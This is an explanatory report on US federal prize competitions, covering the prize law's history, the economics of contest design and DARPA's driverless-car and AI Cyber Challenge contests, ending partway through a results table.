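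In 2014 and 2015, the department's solar energy office noticed that fewer new companies were applying for its funding each year. Staff spoke with hundreds of start-ups, investors and others about what would attract them, then wrote a 40-page proposal for a prize with several stages and rising payments. Their managers thought it too risky and asked them to stop pursuing it.

The proposal succeeded two years later, largely for political reasons. In 2017 a new administration was announcing tariffs on imported solar equipment and wanted to show that it was also helping American manufacturers. Senior leaders approved the proposal within a few weeks. Staff and department lawyers then got the authority delegated to lower-level officials. The programme began with one $3 million prize in 2018 and has since grown to more than 100 competitions across more than 20 offices.

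The Department of Health and Human Services moved much faster. Its Secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, delegated the new general authority in October 2011, nine months after it became law, and the department ran more than 100 competitions between fiscal years 2014 and 2018. The contrast suggests that delegation matters, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference it caused, because a Secretary who delegates early probably also wants more prizes.

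### How the practice spread

OSTP, OMB and GSA dealt with the more routine obstacles. In July 2011, GSA set up a list of companies that agencies could hire to design and run competitions. In August, OMB sent agencies' chief lawyers a memo that answered common questions, such as whether agencies could fund prizes of up to $50 million from existing appropriations. Agencies also worried about the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts how they collect information from the public, and OMB issued guidance on the Act in March 2012.

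Agency staff also learned from one another. The White House brought together nearly 200 people from more than 35 agencies in April 2010, and GSA then ran a network where they could exchange advice. Its mailing list had more than 730 members by 2019. OSTP and GSA had trained more than 1,500 federal staff by August 2016, and the two offices published a practical guide that December.

NASA, which had more experience running competitions than most agencies, opened a centre in November 2011 to help other agencies run them. The centre still does this. In June 2026 the health department used it to launch a prize of up to $2.04 million for ways to make and distribute medical supplies faster in an emergency, according to NASA's *Department of Health and Human Services Digital Stockpile & Manufacturing Response Network*.

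Most of this history comes from Dorgelo, who helped bring it about, and it is impossible to know how many prizes agencies would have run with the law alone. The support reached many people, but only five agencies had full-time prize staff in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How many prizes, and how much money

Agencies reported 97 active competitions in fiscal year 2014 and 199 in 2022, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Implementation of Federal Prize and Citizen Science Authority* (2024). Competitions under the general law rose from 34 to 84, so more than half of those in 2022 still relied on other powers. The real increase in competitions may be smaller, because reporting is voluntary and the online system that OSTP introduced partway through the period may have led agencies to report competitions they would previously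 have left out. A competition that stays open for several years can also be counted once in each year.

Totals since 2010 also differ. The Federation of American Scientists reports more than 2,000 competitions by the end of fiscal year 2022, while USA.gov's *How to participate in a federal challenge* gives over 1,600.

Most of these competitions are small. The median number of participants in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 was 33, although one contest attracted almost 14,000. The Congressional Research Service has calculated purses for competitions under the general law:

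| Fiscal year | Active competitions | Total offered | Average purse | Median purse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7 | $247,000 | $35,286 | $34,500 |
| 2016 | 63 | Over $30 million | $527,947 | $41,590 |
| 2018 | 67 | Over $37 million | $592,136 | $80,000 |

The average prize purse rose fifteenfold between 2011 and 2016 because a few agencies began to offer large prizes. The typical purse stayed near $40,000 during that period, then almost doubled in the next two years.

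The funding rule may be part of the reason most purses are so small. A manager who wants to offer $5 million has to set aside all of it at the start, usually from a budget that could pay for other research that year. The law does not otherwise explain the small purses, since a competition that awards less than $1 million does not need the agency head's approval.

These figures are for money offered, not money awarded. In 2004, for example, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert, and paid nothing because no vehicle finished the course. Agencies also sometimes pay more winners than they had planned.

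According to CSET, 814 competitions awarded a total of about $243 million between 2010 and 2020. The government spent $1.3 trillion on research and development in that period, so prizes made up less than 2 cents of every $100. Kalil had proposed more prize money for a single year than was awarded in the whole period, even excluding his vaccine commitments. The award total does not include what agencies spent running the contests or what entrants spent competing.

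CSET counted 129 competitions for 2024, though its method may differ from OSTP's. Of these, 27 concerned AI or cybersecurity and offered more than $36 million, nearly all of it from the Department of Defense.

### The closing of Challenge.gov

Challenge.gov closed on March 30, 2026, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The government moved its content to two other sites. USA.gov now lists open competitions, which in 2026 included a DARPA contest to automate surgery and a NASA contest on communications for lunar landers (*Browse active challenges from the government*). Agencies fill in a form to add a competition (*Information for federal challenge managers*, 2026). The guidance for agency staff is now on GSA's *Prize competitions* page.

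The closure creates no legal difficulty for agencies, because the prize law mentions Challenge.gov only as an example of a public website where they can publish a notice. It is more of a problem for people studying federal prizes. USA.gov lists only active competitions, and *Other challenges from the federal government* (2026) directs readers to a GitHub archive for competitions from before 2026. A competition that opens and closes in 2026 or later could be hard to trace. The official statistics are also out of date. The law requires a report to Congress every two years, but the latest one on GSA's list covers fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

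## Setting the purse, the entry rules and the scoring of a prize

The prize law requires an agency to announce the purse, the entry rules and the basis for choosing a winner, but mostly lets the agency decide what these are. Economists have studied these choices with simple models and, more recently, with data from thousands of online contests. Their work suggests that a bigger purse or more entrants often improves the winning entry less than a sponsor might expect.

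### How much entrants spend

In the simplest model of a contest, an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the entrants' total spending. A team that spends $30,000 of a $100,000 total has a 30% chance. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

Suppose the purse is V, one entrant spends x, and its rivals together spend R. The entrant's expected gain is V × x/(x + R) − x. It does best to stop when one more dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × R/(x + R)² = 1. If n entrants are all alike, they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x. Putting that into the condition gives three results:

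- Each entrant spends V(n − 1)/n².
- All of them together spend V(n − 1)/n.
- Each expects to gain V/n², after subtracting what it spent.

With a purse of $1 million, the figures are:

| Entrants | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 7 | $122,449 | $857,143 | $20,408 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |

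Each entrant spends less as the field grows, because its chance of winning falls. Total spending rises towards the purse but never reaches it.

If entry also costs $20,000, for insurance, paperwork and travel to the test site, seven teams will enter, because each expects to gain slightly more than that. An eighth would cut everyone's expected gain to $15,625, so it stays out. The seven teams spend $857,000 on their work and $140,000 on entry, which together is almost the whole purse.

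In this model the number of entrants is roughly the square root of the purse divided by the entry cost. An agency that wants 14 entrants instead of seven can either raise the purse to $4 million or keep the purse as it is and cut the entry cost to $5,000, perhaps by lending test equipment or waiving the insurance requirement. Cutting the entry cost is much cheaper for the agency, but each team would then spend only about $66,000 on its work, compared with $265,000 under the larger purse.

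The model assumes that entrants are equally able, know how many rivals they have, choose their spending at the same time and care only about their average winnings. It also assumes a single prize that somebody always wins. Real contests break most of these assumptions. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the formula for entrants who value winning differently. If one team values winning at $1 million and its only rival values it at $500,000, they spend about $222,000 and $111,000, a third less in total than two teams that both value it at $1 million. The team that values winning more can spend less than it would against an equal rival because its opponent is spending less. Weak entrants may also give up, which is one reason to put beginners and experts in separate divisions.

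### Why a sponsor may still want many entrants

A sponsor usually needs one good answer, so it cares more about the best entry than the average. Suppose the quality of each entry is an independent random draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected quality of the best of n entries is then n/(n + 1). (The n random points divide the line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the best point lies one gap below the top.) The expected best is 0.67 with two entries, 0.91 with ten and 0.95 with twenty.

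The first few extra entrants bring most of the benefit, and its size depends on how much the entries differ. If every entry would score between 0.45 and 0.55, having ten entrants instead of two raises the expected best score by only 0.02. Extra entrants also add little if they all use the same method, because they will tend to fail together. In the model in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008), each new entrant makes the others try less hard but also gives the sponsor another chance of an exceptional answer.

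Programming contests run by the company TopCoder provide unusually good evidence on which effect is larger. TopCoder divides competitors into "rooms" of up to 20 people, gives every room the same problems and ranks people within their room. Some people who register do not turn up, so one room may have 15 competitors and another 20, largely by chance. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) compares rooms that worked on the same problem, adjusting for competitors' skill. Its data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 and 9,661 contests, counting each room's work on each problem as one contest.

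| Score | Change for each added competitor |
|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.63 points |
| Best score, all problems | −0.88 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Best score, problems needing one kind of knowledge | −5.46 points |
| Best score, problems combining several kinds | +2.19 points |

Five extra competitors lowered the average score of 283 by about 8%. The effect on the best score depended on the problem. One problem asked how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge over the edge of a table. It needed only a standard piece of mathematics, and 82% of the answers were correct. On such problems, extra rivals only discouraged people. Another problem, about basketball strategy, combined geometry with two other subjects, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On problems of that type, a larger field improved the best answer.

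These contests lasted 75 minutes, so "effort" meant concentration, not money, and nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people. The study is therefore little help in deciding whether a three-year hardware prize should have two entrants or ten. But it supports the theory's main prediction, that a large field is most useful when nobody knows which approach will work.

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015), a later study of 2,775 TopCoder contestants, found that most contestants did worse as rivals were added, while the most skilled did better. A bigger field may therefore harm the winning entry less than the typical one, even without counting the greater chance that some entry succeeds by luck.

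The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) recommended experiments with federal prizes. It argued that a purse much larger than the cost of competing makes sense only if many very different approaches might work. Otherwise the extra money pays for duplicated effort and more entries to judge. It also said the purse should be larger the further the goal is from anything entrants could sell.

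### Showing entrants the scores

In a contest that lasts for weeks, the sponsor can post running scores on a public leaderboard. This may discourage a team that has fallen far behind, but it may also spur on a team that would otherwise have stopped too early, thinking its entry was good enough.

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied the effect of leaderboards on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. They used 57 contests, with an average purse of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams, to model when teams keep working and when they quit. All 57 had leaderboards, so they used the model to estimate what would have happened without them. They estimated that a leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, mainly because stronger teams kept going, but lowered the best score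 in about a fifth of the contests.

They then ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They randomly assigned 220 students to 44 contests of five people each, with a $50 gift card for the winner, and showed a leaderboard in half of the contests. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in those without one. The best score was also lower without a leaderboard, by 30% of the average best score. These effects are far larger than the model's, perhaps because students competing for $50 had little other reason to continue.

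Lemus and Marshall also estimate that in most of the 57 Kaggle contests the entrants' total costs exceeded the purse, which can't happen in the simple model. Their figure is probably too high, because it multiplies the number of submissions by the average cost of a possible submission, and teams would have submitted mostly when the cost was low. Still, entrants often want more than the money. Companies such as Google and Facebook have encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating, and TopCoder's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that people performed about as well without a cash prize.

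### A fixed target or a fixed date

A sponsor can pay the first entrant to reach a target, as Orteig's transatlantic flight prize did, or the best entrant on a given date, as most Kaggle contests do. Challenge Works, whose business is running prizes, advises in its review *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* that a race to a target favours speed, while a best-entry contest favours quality and novelty but is harder to judge.

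If a prize is awarded for reaching a target, the sponsor has to guess how hard the problem is. If the target is too easy, the sponsor pays for something that was about to happen anyway. If it is too hard, entrants discount the purse by the chance that nobody will win. If they put that chance at 50%, a $1 million purse is worth only $500,000 to them, and the field in the earlier example shrinks from seven to five. If the prize instead goes to the best entry by a set date, the sponsor always gets a ranking, but the top entry may be useless, so the rules should usually set a minimum standard as well.

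Netflix combined a fixed target with a deadline for the best score. In 2006 it offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own, and more than 5,000 teams entered. When a team passed 10% in 2009, the rules allowed the other teams 30 days to beat its score. Two teams finished with the same score, and Netflix paid the one that had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

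### One winner or several

Dividing the purse can sharply reduce effort. Suppose two equal teams compete for $1 million, with $600,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. Each team is sure of $400,000, so it competes only for the remaining $200,000. In the simple model, each team spends $50,000, a fifth of what it would spend if the winner took everything.

The case for several prizes is stronger when teams dislike risk or differ in ability. A small company may refuse to enter a contest it will probably lose, and a second prize gives a middling team a realistic chance of winning something. But in their Rethink Priorities review, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found no scheme that was clearly better. For an agency that mainly wants new companies to enter a field, several prizes seem sensible, even if each company then spends a little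 less.

### Paying in stages

A sponsor can also spread the purse over time. XPRIZE Carbon Removal, a $100 million contest to take carbon dioxide out of the air, set aside up to $15 million for 15 teams after the first year. It kept $50 million for the winner and $30 million for three runners-up. Early payments help poorer teams, and they also affect how hard all teams work at each stage. If the only payment comes at the end, leading at the halfway point is worth little because rivals still have plenty of time to catch up. An early payment gives teams a reason to start sooner, but it leaves less money for the finish.

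Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, estimated the overall effect with a new model of the Kaggle contests. They compared several ways of dividing the same purse with a single payment at the end:

| Design | Change in submissions, rule tuned to each contest | Change in submissions, same rule for all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Two payments to the leader, halfway and at the end | +13% | +13% |
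| Six payments to the leader, at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| Whole purse to the first team past a milestone score | +31% | −85% |
| One payment at a milestone score, one at the end | +37% | +8% |

Payments on fixed dates worked about as well when every contest used the same rule as when the rule was tailored to each contest. Milestone payments worked well only when the sponsor knew how hard the problem was, and sponsors usually don't know that in a new field. An agency that is unsure of the difficulty should therefore set dates in advance and pay whoever is leading on each one, or at least hold back some of the money until the end of the contest.

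The best score improved much less than the number of submissions grew, gaining under 0.05 standard deviations even with the most successful design. The study also found that a well-designed staged purse could match a single final payment on 52% of the budget, and recommends staging to save money. Together, though, the two results also imply that the size of the purse made little difference to the best score in these contests. An experiment with students, in which the first team to pass a milestone received 30% of the purse, showed larger gains than the model had predicted.

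### Sharing what entrants learn

Competitors have a reason to keep their findings secret. If seven teams are trying to build the lead detector from the earlier example, all seven may separately discover that the same dye doesn't work. Researchers funded by grants might have shared that result at a conference.

A sponsor can reduce this waste by requiring teams to publish their methods before they collect a payment, as Netflix did with its smaller progress prizes. But publishing helps rivals catch up with the leading team, so the early payment must be large enough to make up for that. The National Research Council warned that if winning work goes into the public domain, the purse has to be much larger, because the winner gives up whatever it could have earned by selling the invention.

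Teams can also share by merging. *Teamwork in Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) found that teamwork improved the results of online contests, but that teams were hard to form and only some partnerships were productive. Contest rules should at least allow mergers until fairly late, by which time entrants know whose work would complement their own.

### Adding a contract to the prize

A government often wants to buy the winning invention as well as reward it. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017) argue in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that the manufacturing contract can then be a better reward than cash, so it is usually a mistake to pay the inventor a cash prize and give the contract to the cheapest supplier.

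Their argument depends on what the agency can observe. If it knew every supplier's costs, it could pay the manufacturer exactly what the work cost, and the obvious plan would be right. But only the suppliers know their own costs, so the agency has to leave some profit in the contract for whoever wins it. It can use that profit to encourage invention by favouring the inventor when it awards the contract. The inventor will then sometimes win despite having slightly higher costs than a rival, a loss the agency accepts because it can pay the inventor less in cash.

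In the model, the best policy has three parts. The agency favours the inventor if the invention is valuable and handicaps the inventor if it is not, so that nobody can use a poor idea to win a profitable contract. It adds a cash prize only when the invention is so valuable that the contract is too small a reward. If several inventors compete, it never splits the cash prize.

Chile has used a version of this for airports. Companies that proposed the first two projects received a bonus of 20 percentage points when they bid for the work, and the company that proposed the third received 10. The US Defense Department can move from a prototype to a production contract without a new competition if it chose the prototype competitively and the prototype succeeded.

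The theory assumes that everyone can verify the invention's value and that the inventor can't sell it elsewhere. It applies well to a faster scanner for military hospitals, where the government is the buyer and can measure speed. It doesn't help with a mathematical method or a safety test that anyone can copy once it is published, because there is nothing left to manufacture.

### Choosing what to measure

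A good score is easy to check, hard to game and close to what the sponsor wants. TopCoder's contests do well on the first two criteria. A computer runs each entry against hundreds of test cases, including odd ones that a careless programmer would miss. Competitors then have 15 minutes to read one another's code and propose a test that will break it. A competitor gains 50 points for a successful challenge, which also erases the rival's score on that problem, and loses 25 points for a failed one. Challenging an entry is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of breaking it is better than one in three.

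Testing entries can cost more than the purse. If a laboratory charged $10,000 to test each lead detector, judging 200 entries would cost $2 million. The agency could have a panel screen the entries on paper first, but it would then rely on the kind of expert guesswork that a prize is supposed to avoid. Slow tests also cause disputes. The Longitude Prize judges had to send John Harrison's clock across the Atlantic to test it. When it passed, they suspected luck and demanded a second voyage.

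**Entrants can game some scoring methods.** A team that can submit hundreds of predictions and see each score can keep adjusting its entry until it fits the test data by chance. Kaggle therefore splits the test data in two. The public leaderboard shows scores on one part during the contest. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. Lemus and Marshall studied 57 contests, and the team leading the public leaderboard at the close won only 29 of them. Hiding data does not stop outright cheating. The winners of a 2019 Kaggle contest about pet adoption had obtained some of the hidden answers and disguised them in their code, and Kaggle did not disqualify them until January 2020. Paying according to sales has a similar weakness. Challenge Works cites a theoretical paper in which inventors inflate their reward by buying their own products.

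**A score can miss the real aim.** Netflix's score was easy to compute and hard to fake, but it measured only how accurately the software predicted ratings. The contest gave teams no reason to keep their software simple, and the winning entry combined more than a hundred models. Netflix never put the whole system into use because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

Few sponsors can write down every quality they want in a winning entry. A 2018 paper by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, which Challenge Works summarises, therefore recommends letting winners keep their patents. A team that only wants the purse will build a lead detector that passes the accuracy test, even if it breaks when dropped, but the hope of selling the detector gives a team a reason to make it sturdy. Patents provide this incentive only if there are customers who can tell a good product from a bad one.

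Unreliable judging also reduces entrants' effort. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) uses the general version of the Tullock model, which includes a number for how strongly the result depends on effort. Halving that number from its standard value of 1 cuts what each of two equal entrants spends on a $1 million prize from $250,000 to $125,000. An agency that spends less on judging may therefore lose more in entrants' effort than it saves.

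If an agency corrects a bad measure halfway through a contest, teams that have spent their own money working to the original rules could reasonably feel cheated, and others might stay away from its next contest. A small trial round with a small purse is a better time to discover loopholes.

### When theory favours a prize over a grant

Kudymowa and colleagues found no consensus among economists about when to use a prize instead of a grant. Economic models do suggest some conditions for choosing a prize, which looks much better when most of them hold.

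Before offering a prize, an agency should be able to recognise a good answer, but it need not know who will find it. If it already knows which team is best, it can fund that team directly and spare the others the expense of competing. A prize is more attractive when good candidates are hard to identify, or when the agency can't tell whether a grant recipient is working hard.

The problem should also be difficult but not hopeless. In a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, which Challenge Works summarises, prizes work best when success is neither almost certain nor very unlikely, and when few people can do the research. If success is almost certain, several teams will succeed and all but one will have wasted their money, so the agency should hire somebody instead. If success is very unlikely, a team would need an enormous purse to justify the risk. A shortage of capable researchers helps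 because even a generous purse won't attract so many teams that effort is wasted.

To set the purse, the agency needs a rough idea of what the answer is worth and what it will cost to find. Wright's ideal purse equals the invention's value to society, which agencies rarely know. If the purse is too small, nobody serious enters and the agency loses mainly time. If it is too large, the entrants bear most of the waste, which does not appear in the agency's accounts.

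Finally, a prize works only if entrants can pay for their work until someone wins, and if the answer is worth more than what they would have learned from one another along the way. When most of the value lies in partial results, failed experiments and shared tools, a grant is usually better, because the agency can require researchers to publish and they don't risk losing a purse by helping a rival.

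## DARPA's staged challenges, from driverless cars to automatic software repair

DARPA has run the best-known federal prize contests, usually in several rounds so that teams can learn from failure and try again. Between 2004 and 2007 it held three races for driverless vehicles. It then used the same approach for software that finds and repairs security flaws, first in a 2016 tournament and later in the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which had $29.5 million in prizes. The races helped to build an industry, though nobody has measured how much. The AI Cyber Challenge produced much better data, which suggest that the winner succeeded more through reliability than through clever methods.

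### A desert race that nobody finished

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), few research groups were working on the problem, and their prototypes often moved very slowly. DARPA wanted vehicles that averaged 15 to 20 miles per hour over rough ground, and it hoped to attract people who had never worked on a military problem. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Teams could not use federal money, so they had to find sponsors or pay for the work themselves.

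Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 qualified for the race on March 13, 2004, and two of those withdrew before the start. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck. Another stopped at a rock the size of a football, one flipped over at its first right-angle turn, and a high-school team's entry hit a wall in the starting area.

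DARPA nevertheless told Congress that the event had met its goals. Its evidence included more than 450 television news segments and over 200 emails from people interested in a second race. News coverage is a poor measure of progress in robotics, but DARPA also wanted to bring more people into the field. The applications for the next race are better evidence that it did, since 195 teams applied and 160 of them were new.

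### From the desert to city streets

DARPA announced a second race the day after the first and later doubled the prize to $2 million. It also saw far more of the vehicles in action before choosing its finalists. Staff watched videos from 136 teams, visited 118 of them to see their vehicles drive a 200-metre course, and held eight days of trials for the best 43 (DARPA, *Report to Congress*, 2006).

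In October 2005, five of the 23 vehicles that started completed a 132-mile desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's. All but one of the vehicles went further than the best vehicle in 2004.

The extra $1 million probably explains little of this improvement. Teams had 19 more months to prepare and had seen what went wrong the first time. DARPA had also published the 2004 teams' technical papers, so newcomers such as Stanford, which formed its team only in July 2004, could build on earlier attempts. The course was different and ten miles shorter, so the distances are not strictly comparable. Running the event cost DARPA $7.8 million, almost four times the prize.

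The 2007 Urban Challenge took place on a former air base. DARPA (2006) announced a 60-mile course that vehicles had to complete in under six hours while obeying traffic laws, merging with moving cars and crossing busy junctions. About 150 officials judged the driving using the California driver's handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

DARPA also reversed its ban on federal support. It offered eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance, while others could still enter at their own expense, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a post by Princeton's PAVE team. The three prizewinners, Carnegie Mellon ($2 million), Stanford ($1 million) and Virginia Tech ($500,000), had all received grants. The money may have helped them, or DARPA may have been good at picking strong teams.

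| Race | Teams at the outset | Vehicles in the final | Finished | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, desert | 106 | 15 | 0 | $1 million, not awarded |
| 2005, desert | 195 | 23 | 5 | $2 million |
| 2007, city | 89 | 11 | 6 | $2 million |

DARPA's authority to award cash prizes lapsed while teams were preparing for the 2007 challenge, and the agency planned to give the winners trophies instead until a senior Pentagon official approved the money, New Atlas reported. The field that year was less than half the size of the previous one, according to Scientific American (2007). Doubt about the prizes, the harder task, or both may have deterred some teams.

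### What the races led to

Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009 and recruited people from several of the competing teams. The project later became the company Waymo. Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's team, went on to run Google's project and then co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks.

One of the most useful inventions came from a team that did badly, so a sponsor that looked only at the winners would have missed it. Team DAD's vehicle covered only 26 miles in the 2005 race, but it carried a new rotating sensor that used 64 lasers to measure distances in every direction. Velodyne, the company behind the team, sold the sensor to other competitors for the 2007 race and later to much of the industry.

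Oshkosh, which built the fifth vehicle to finish in 2005, developed driverless trucks for the Marine Corps, and Torc Robotics, which came out of the Virginia Tech team, worked on smaller vehicles for the Marines. But the military fell far short of Congress's goal of having a third of combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015, and the largest effects of the challenges were civilian.

Ten years on, DARPA (2014) conceded that the effects of the races were not easy to quantify. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's own money, so some of the expertise was older than the prize. Cheaper computers and better machine learning would have arrived without the races, and companies later spent billions of dollars. The races did bring together people who had each helped to build a complete working vehicle, and Google hired some of them. This probably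 brought driverless cars forward by some years, but any figure would be a guess because there is no comparable field without a race to measure against.

### Running the contest again

No team won DARPA's driverless car challenge in 2004. Repeating the challenge let DARPA recover from setting too hard a target and gave teams a reason to keep working after they failed. Carnegie Mellon's team got stuck in 2004, came second in 2005 and won in 2007. Repeating a challenge does mean that the sponsor has to pay for a whole event each time.

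DARPA later used contests for radio communication, disaster robots, rocket launches and underground exploration. Its Robotics Challenge had three planned events, and DARPA made the final harder after teams did well in the second event in 2013. A sponsor that has announced only one target can't easily adjust the difficulty in this way.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, machines competed to find security flaws in specially written programs, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' without human help. The Pentagon later awarded an $8 million contract to develop the winner, Mayhem, into a product and a $45 million contract to deploy it across defence networks, according to CSET. Together, the contracts were worth more than 25 times the $2 million first prize. They are evidence that the military wanted the product, but not that its networks became safer. The tournament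 also helped to sustain the field of automated software security. Shellphish, a team of academic hackers that came third, reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge nine years later.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge paid its teams

By 2023, large language models could write and explain code. In August of that year, DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether they could help protect open-source software, on which much critical infrastructure depends. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch flaws without human involvement. ARPA-H, the federal agency for ambitious health research, joined in 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the results into use, according to its article *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

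DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) divided the money among three stages:

| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for small firms, March 2024 | Seven of $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Seven of $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

The payments to small firms were legally prizes but worked much like grants. Companies submitted a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages, which a government panel judged mainly on feasibility and technical approach. The winners each received $1 million before they had to show a working system, which made it easier for firms without savings to compete. DARPA had committed 71% of the purse to stages before the final.

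To win money in the semifinal or final, a team had to beat the best publicly available tools as well as its rivals. Finalists also had to release the code of their systems from both rounds within two weeks of the final. Software they had owned before the contest and commercial products they relied on were exempt. If a team failed to publish its code, DARPA could publish it instead. The $2 million semifinal prizes probably made this condition easier to accept.

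Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their AI models, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft contributed cloud computing and expertise. The rules barred these companies from competing.

### Planted flaws in real software

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal and seven reached the final. The fullest account of the final is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the finalists' code, DARPA's competition database and discussions with organisers and teams. Members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the contest, are among its co-authors, so the group had unusually good access but also some reason to judge the contest generously.

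The organisers took real open-source projects, such as a program that analyses network traffic and a library that reads PDF files, and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, because a language model might have memorised flaws that were already public. Teams had 12 hours for tasks that covered a whole program and six hours for tasks that covered only a recent change to the code. Eight of the 48 scored tasks had no planted flaw, so a system could find only flaws that were already in the code.

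The final lasted about 143 hours, and teams could not touch their systems during it. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. Zhang and colleagues report that three unscored practice rounds exposed faults in the teams' systems and the organisers' equipment that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

### The scoring formula

According to DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system could earn points on each task in four ways:

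- **Proof:** an input that makes the program crash, showing that the flaw is real, was worth 2 points.
- **Patch:** a correction that removes the flaw without breaking the program was worth 6 points.
- **Assessment:** a correct judgement on whether a bug report from another tool was genuine was worth 1 point.
- **Bundle:** correctly linking the proof, patch and bug report for the same flaw added up to 7 points. A wrong link turned the bonus into a penalty.

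DARPA multiplied the score for each proof, patch and assessment by 0.5 + (time left)/(2 × total time), which falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. It then multiplied the team's total for the task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions on that task that were accurate.

Suppose a system submits a proof almost immediately, for 2 points, and a patch halfway through, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Linking them correctly adds half their sum, 3.25, for a total of 9.75. If the system also makes three wrong submissions on that task, r is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.9375, which lowers the total to 9.1 points.

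Patches were worth three times as much as proofs because software maintainers need repairs more than another list of problems. The penalty for errors was mild. A system right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one right 40% of the time lost 13%. The organisers wanted to discourage spam without punishing unusual methods, but volunteer maintainers might not welcome a tool that is usually wrong.

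DARPA also had to forbid some tricks that would have scored well. For example, a system could not delete every instruction that releases memory. This would prevent errors caused by releasing the same memory twice, but the program would slowly use up the computer's memory. Teams also could not find the organisers' changes by comparing the code with the public version or looking for the organisers' writing style.

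### What the seven systems found

DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 of the 70 flaws planted in the final, or 77%, and patched 43, or 61%. The administrators later established that only 63 flaws had been planted, which raised the shares to 86% found and 68% patched. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the systems identified, which would be 80%.

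The semifinal figures below come from slides that Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager, presented at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The final figures use the corrected total.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
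| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

These totals pool the results of all the teams, so they say more about what the field could do than about any one system.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches at the time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of them with patches, across ten projects.

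DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof, patch, assessment or bundle. That is hard to reconcile with the $359,000 the teams spent in the final, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. If all seven teams had found, patched and correctly linked every planted flaw and judged all 13 bug reports correctly, they would have had only about 1,400. The $152 figure presumably leaves out some spending or counts duplicates. It also excludes the prize money and two years of engineering. DARPA compares it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, but those payments are for real flaws rather than planted ones.

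### Reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin. The table shows points after accuracy penalties, as reported by Zhang and colleagues, and the share of submissions that were correct, as reported in Carney's slides. The final score also includes a few points for assessing bug reports.

| Team | Finding flaws | Patching | Linking | Correct submissions | Final score |
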